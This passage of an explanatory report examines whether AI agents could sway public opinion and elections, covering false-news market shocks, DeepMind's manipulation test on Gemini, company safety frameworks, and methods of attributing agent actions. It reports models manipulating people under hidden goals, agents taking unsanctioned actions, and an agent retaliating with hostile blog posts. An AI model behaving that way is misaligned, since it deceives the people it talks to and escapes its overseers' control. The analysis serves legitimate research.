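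Stronger login security would have prevented the theft of the account, and a month later Twitter began offering to confirm logins with a code sent to the user's phone. But false reports can also spread without a stolen account. In May 2023, a picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, probably made with AI, spread on Twitter with the help of an account that posed as a Bloomberg news feed. The S&P 500 fell by about 0.3% before the local fire department denied the story.

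The swing was far larger in April 2025, when accounts on X reported that Trump was considering a 90-day pause in his new tariffs. This time CNBC aired the claim and Reuters repeated it, and the S&P 500 went from a loss of more than 4% that morning to a gain of more than 3%. The gain vanished after the White House called the report fake. Traders had reason to find the report believable, and Trump did announce such a pause two days later.

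A trading agent built on a language model might have done better in 2013 than a program that looks for keywords. It could have noticed that no other agency was reporting an explosion, or that White House reporters hadn't mentioned one. But checking takes time, and a firm that waits loses money whenever the news is true. Agents could also create a new problem if many firms ran them on the same model and sources, because they might reach the same wrong conclusion together, just as models in laboratory groups have tended to follow one another.

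Exchanges can slow a fall with trading halts and price limits, but they have to set the thresholds high enough not to interrupt ordinary trading, so a 1% drop can happen without triggering them. Trading firms can act earlier by capping what a program may sell on a single report and requiring a second source for large orders. The second-source rule would have worked against the Syrian Electronic Army, which controlled only one account at the crucial moment. It would be weaker against an operator whose agents had spent months running several small, seemingly unrelated news sites.

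## How do researchers judge whether such influence is plausible?

Researchers judge whether AI agents could influence a public from six kinds of evidence: controlled experiments, simulations, investigations of live campaigns, incident records, capability tests and expert forecasts. These sources err in different directions. For example, experiments with paid volunteers tend to overstate influence, while investigators undercount campaigns because some go undetected. AI companies disagree about how useful testing is for judging this risk. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has set a threshold at which it would treat a model's ability to manipulate people as dangerous. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk in 2025 and relies mostly on monitoring for misuse after release.

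### What each method can show

A controlled experiment can show that a conversation or post changed people's opinions, because researchers randomly assign who receives it. The usual mistake is to assume the result also applies to people who never agreed to take part. Field experiments help, but it would be unethical to test a covert campaign on unsuspecting voters. University of Zurich researchers were criticized for secretly testing AI-written comments on Reddit users.

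Researchers can try out whole campaigns in simulations without harming anyone. But a simulation's result may only reflect its builders' assumptions, such as the update rate in *IO Factory*. Researchers can reduce this problem by trying a range of values and trusting only the conclusions that hold for all of them.

Investigators of live campaigns can establish that real operators did something, and often how they did it. They can't directly count the campaigns they missed, and the ones they catch are probably the careless ones. A method biologists use to count the fish in a lake might help them estimate the total. Suppose one team found 20 covert networks, a second team found 15, and 10 were on both lists. The first team caught two-thirds of the second team's networks. If it also caught two-thirds of all networks, there were about 30, and both teams missed five. However, two teams that look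 for the same clues will miss the same networks, so 30 would be a minimum.

Incident records show what kinds of harm have occurred, but they are a poor guide to how often, because they are compiled largely from news reports and depend on what the press covers. The Australian gym booking made headlines, while most of the 80 or so occasions on which OpenAI lost control of agents did not. A jump in recorded incidents after July 2026 could mean that agents behaved worse, or that companies had started searching their logs and reporters had started asking. A rate is more informative than a count. Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, or 8%, though test runs differ from ordinary use.

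Laboratories and government institutes can run capability tests before a model's release, so the tests can give a warning before anything has happened. Tests that require participants to keep talking to the model overstate its influence, while a short round of testing may miss what a determined operator could get out of it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) therefore treats the result of any single round as a lower bound on what a model can do.

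Expert forecasts can draw on all of this evidence, but experts who have read the same papers tend to make the same mistakes. Vague forecasts also can't be shown to be wrong. When Schroeder and Kunst warned in the Guardian about the 2028 US presidential election, they gave no probability, and "disrupt" could cover almost anything. To be scored, a forecast needs a question with a clear answer, a date and a probability. For example, what is the probability that by the end of 2029 a platform or government will publish evidence that one operator's agents ran at least 10,000 accounts during that election? One common measure, the Brier score, is the square of the gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who said 10% would score 0.01 if no such evidence appeared and 0.81 if it did.

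### A manipulation test, step by step

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that Google DeepMind ran on its model Gemini 3 Pro. The paper distinguishes rational persuasion, which offers reasons that the listener can examine, from manipulation, which bypasses the listener's judgement, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. The test therefore measures both how often the model tries to manipulate people and how often people change their minds or act.

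The researchers recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India for nine studies of public policy, finance and health. In the policy studies, participants rated a national policy from 0 to 100, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three groups. Participants in the first two groups exchanged at least five rounds of messages with Gemini, which had a hidden goal of winning each person over to one side. The researchers instructed Gemini to use particular manipulative techniques with the first group. For the second, they gave it no such instructions and told it not to invent facts or deceive anyone. The third group had no AI and read cards with arguments for one side. Everyone then rated the policy again.

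Next, the researchers asked participants whether they would sign a petition matching their final opinion, and whether they would donate part of a bonus ($3 in the United States) to an invented campaign group. In the finance studies, participants divided an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one and could stake a small bonus on their choice. In the health studies, participants compared two fictitious food supplements.

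Akbulut and colleagues report their results as odds ratios. If 20 of 100 card readers changed their minds, the odds would be 20 to 80, or 0.25. If 30 of 100 people who talked with the model changed theirs, the odds would be 30 to 70, or about 0.43. Dividing the second figure by the first gives an odds ratio of about 1.7. A ratio of 1 means that the model and the cards were equally effective.

Gemini did best in finance, where it beat the cards at changing beliefs and at getting people to stake their bonus. In public policy it beat them at changing beliefs and gathering signatures, but not detectably at raising money. It did worst in health, where people who talked with the version that had only a goal were less likely to become firmer in their existing view than people who read the cards. India differed from the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. Indian participants were more likely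 to act on health and policy, although fewer became firmer in their views. Testing only Americans on politics would therefore have revealed little about how Gemini influences Indians choosing a supplement.

The researchers measured attempts at manipulation by having a second language model search Gemini's replies in the policy studies for eight techniques, such as appeals to guilt and false urgency. They checked its judgements against 5,401 annotations by people. The second model found at least one technique in 30.3% of replies when Gemini was instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% when it was given only a goal. In most comparisons, though, the more manipulative version was no more successful. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with smaller changes of mind, while disparaging other people was associated with larger ones. These are only correlations, and Gemini may have used appeals to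 fear when someone was already resisting.

The researchers used a crude measure of belief change. It counted someone who slipped from 51 to 49 as having changed sides, but not someone whom Gemini argued down from 95 to 55. Participants also couldn't leave the browser window to check anything, as a person at home could. The comparison may understate Gemini's effect, because the cards were also written to persuade. Akbulut and colleagues point out that they tested one model talking to one person, not its effect on a group or what a propagandist could do with its text. The test therefore covers only part of what an agent swarm would need.

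Other developers also cover manipulation in their risk assessments, including xAI in its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) and the Chinese state-backed Shanghai AI Lab in its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025).

### Three ways to treat the risk

Leading AI companies publish frameworks that list dangerous capabilities and set out what the company will do if a model acquires one. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its list in September 2025. The April 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026) sets the threshold at a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" in ways that would reasonably lead to severe additional harm. The company would then have to write a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before releasing the model.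 The framework recommends protecting such a model against theft no more strictly than models that reach its first biological and cyber thresholds, because manipulation causes harm more slowly and society can defend itself.

Google DeepMind calls this threshold exploratory and expects that it may change a lot. The April version was still the newest on the company's list in the summer. The threshold concerns changes that come about through interaction with the model, so a swarm of agents that used short comments to reach many people or create a false consensus might never cross it. A commentary on the update, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, fairly criticises the framework for relying on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

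OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked the risks of persuasion, cyber-attacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion. It now tracks a capability only if the possible harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to undo. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not meet the criteria, but it didn't go through them one by one. Severity is the obvious obstacle, since a manipulated election may not kill anyone or cause damage that can be measured in dollars.

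OpenAI also argued that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole, such as technical standards that record where a picture came from. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company now handles persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying with its tools, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might be treating persuasion as a broader social and regulatory question. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that persuasion had not even made OpenAI's secondary list, which covers risks that need more research. He had thought including persuasion was one of the best things about the first framework.

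Legal rules have since brought the subject back. Companies can voluntarily follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the code and a Californian law. The framework lists harmful manipulation, which it defines to include election interference, as one of four systemic risks. It sets out rising levels of capability for the other three risks but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

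OpenAI's view is reasonable because a campaign's success depends heavily on accounts and reach, which a test of conversation doesn't measure, and because Anthropic found nine influence operations by monitoring how customers used Claude. But such monitoring doesn't cover open-weight models, so a test before release is the developer's last chance to catch a problem with them.

Akbulut and colleagues observe that the European code and the AI Act define harmful manipulation mainly by its harmful results. The act, for example, bans subliminal or exploitative techniques only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Researchers can't ethically cause significant harm to measure it, so the study used small stakes and also counted attempts at manipulation.

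OpenAI's position may change again. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was revising its main framework because its Astra model had come close to a critical level of hacking ability, not because of persuasion. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still cited the framework announcement of April 2025. At the end of October, OpenAI reorganised its rules for model behaviour around five values, including honesty and human agency, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. These rules are one of the places where OpenAI addresses persuasion. It admitted that its current models don't yet fully follow the new version.

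### What the international assessment concluded

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the closest thing to a joint expert assessment. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired it, more than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, the report concludes that AI-generated content can measurably change people's beliefs in experiments, and that content from models trained with more computing power was more likely to do so. But it also concludes that there is still little evidence that such content manipulates people at scale.

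The experts were therefore much more confident about manipulation in the laboratory than outside it. Few people have the data to look for manipulation, so "little evidence" doesn't show that it is rare. The report also appeared on 3 February, months before the disclosures about IntelEye and the other campaigns that ran on open-weight models. Those cases add evidence that operators use agents, but hardly any that the agents changed many people's minds.

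### Did the agent choose it, or its operator?

To find out who chose an act, an investigator needs three things: the logs, the prompts and a way to run the agent again.

Complete logs record every text the model received, every output, and every action with its time, so an investigator could use them to check whether an order came before the act. The texts include the operator's messages, the agent's personality file and its stored memories. The investigator also needs earlier versions of these texts, which in the matplotlib case might show who wrote the line about not standing down.

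Logs are also stronger evidence when someone other than the operator keeps a copy. A company that serves a closed model has its own record of what customers asked for, but an operator who runs an open-weight model on a private computer has the only copy and can edit it. Gaskell gave a journalist its own logs, which are weaker evidence than a copy from the company whose model it used.

Even a full log doesn't show what the agent would have done with different instructions. To find out, researchers have to restore the starting conditions and run the agent many times, changing one thing at a time. In the manipulation test, for example, instructions to manipulate raised the share of manipulative replies from 8.8% to 30.3%. The instructions therefore account for roughly 70% of the manipulative replies given under them, and the rest would probably have occurred anyway. This estimate is approximate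 because the researchers had told the comparison version not to deceive.

For the matplotlib case, researchers could give an agent the published personality file, reject its code a hundred times on a private copy of the site, and count the hostile blog posts. They could then repeat the trial without the line about standing down. If posts appeared often without any order to attack, the operator's story would be more believable. If posts almost never appeared, the operator could still be telling the truth, because rare behaviour will occur somewhere when many agents are running. If 10,000 agents each had a proposal rejected and one in a thousand retaliated, ten people would be attacked, and reporters would write about those ten. Reruns can show that a behaviour is possible and what makes it more likely, but researchers need the logs to establish what happened in a particular case.

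Researchers sometimes can't rerun an incident. METR's investigators had no access to the main model behind the Hugging Face attack. Even with access, they would have had to recreate the messages of about 1,200 agents that were reacting to one another.

### What would have happened anyway?

Even after researchers establish that AI agents acted, they still need to estimate what the election result would have been without them, because candidates gain and lose votes for many reasons.

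One method compares places that a campaign targeted with places it left alone. Suppose a candidate rose from 48% to 50% in the targeted districts and from 47% to 48.5% elsewhere. The campaign might have caused the half-point difference between those gains. This works only if support would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the campaign. Operators tend to violate that assumption by choosing places where opinion is already shifting. A platform's sudden removal of fake accounts might allow a better comparison, provided its timing was unrelated to local politics.

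Researchers also need very large samples to detect small effects. To reliably detect a half-point difference in vote share, a simple experiment would need about 160,000 people in each of two groups. With 750 in each group, it would reliably detect only differences of about seven points or more. A study of some 1,500 people, like the one on the Russian posts of 2016, can therefore rule out large persuasive effects but not a small one that could decide a very close race.

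The same question applies to institutions, such as the European Commission after the Hugging Face attack. Plans, staffing decisions and drafts from before the attack are the best evidence, because they cannot have been responses to it.

### Will agents swing a national election?

In a country with 10 million voters, a candidate who leads by half a point is ahead by 50,000 votes. To make the other candidate win, an operator would have to switch slightly more than 25,000 votes, since each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. If 7 in 1,000 people who see the campaign switch, the rate estimated for a real advertisement, about 3.6 million of the leader's supporters would have to see it. By comparison, the Iranian network had 79,400 followers. If the operator instead tried to keep the leader's supporters at home, more than 50,000 would have to stay away, because each one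 removes a vote without adding one to the other side.

The claim that agents will do this depends on all six of the scenarios' assumptions, and different evidence bears on each.

| What the claim needs | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents keep up their personas until polling day | Logs from a real campaign show months of consistent work with little human correction | Staff had to fix or restart the agents every few days |
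| The operator can get enough accounts | Aged accounts stay cheap in the last weeks before a vote | Platforms close accounts faster than the operator can replace them |
| Millions of voters who might switch see the posts | Platform data show real users from the target group among the viewers | Most views come from fake accounts or committed supporters |
| Seeing the posts changes votes | A very large field trial finds a difference in actual votes or turnout | Opinions shift in surveys but drift back before the vote |
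| Nobody stops the campaign in time | Investigators find a large network only after the election | Platforms quickly find test campaigns that researchers have planted with permission |
| Institutions fail to limit the damage | Officials and newsrooms repeat the campaign's claims, or stay silent | Prompt warnings reduce belief in the claims among people who saw them |

The fourth row is the hardest to fill in, because it needs the largest study and the ballot is secret. The third would be much easier, since the platforms already hold the data, but outside researchers mostly can't get it.

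The assumptions in the rows aren't independent, so multiplying their probabilities could mislead a forecaster. A government with money and patience could satisfy several at once, and a very close race reduces the reach and persuasion it needs. Treating the six assumptions as independent would give about 26% if each had a probability of 80%, and less than 2% if each had a probability of 50%.

The wording of the claim matters at least as much. "Agents will swing the next American presidential election" is about one election, while "Agents will swing a national election" would be true if it happened in any country. If agents had a 1% chance of swinging each of 50 independent elections, they would have about a 40% chance of swinging at least one. A sceptic who doubts the first claim and an alarmed researcher who believes the second could therefore both be right.
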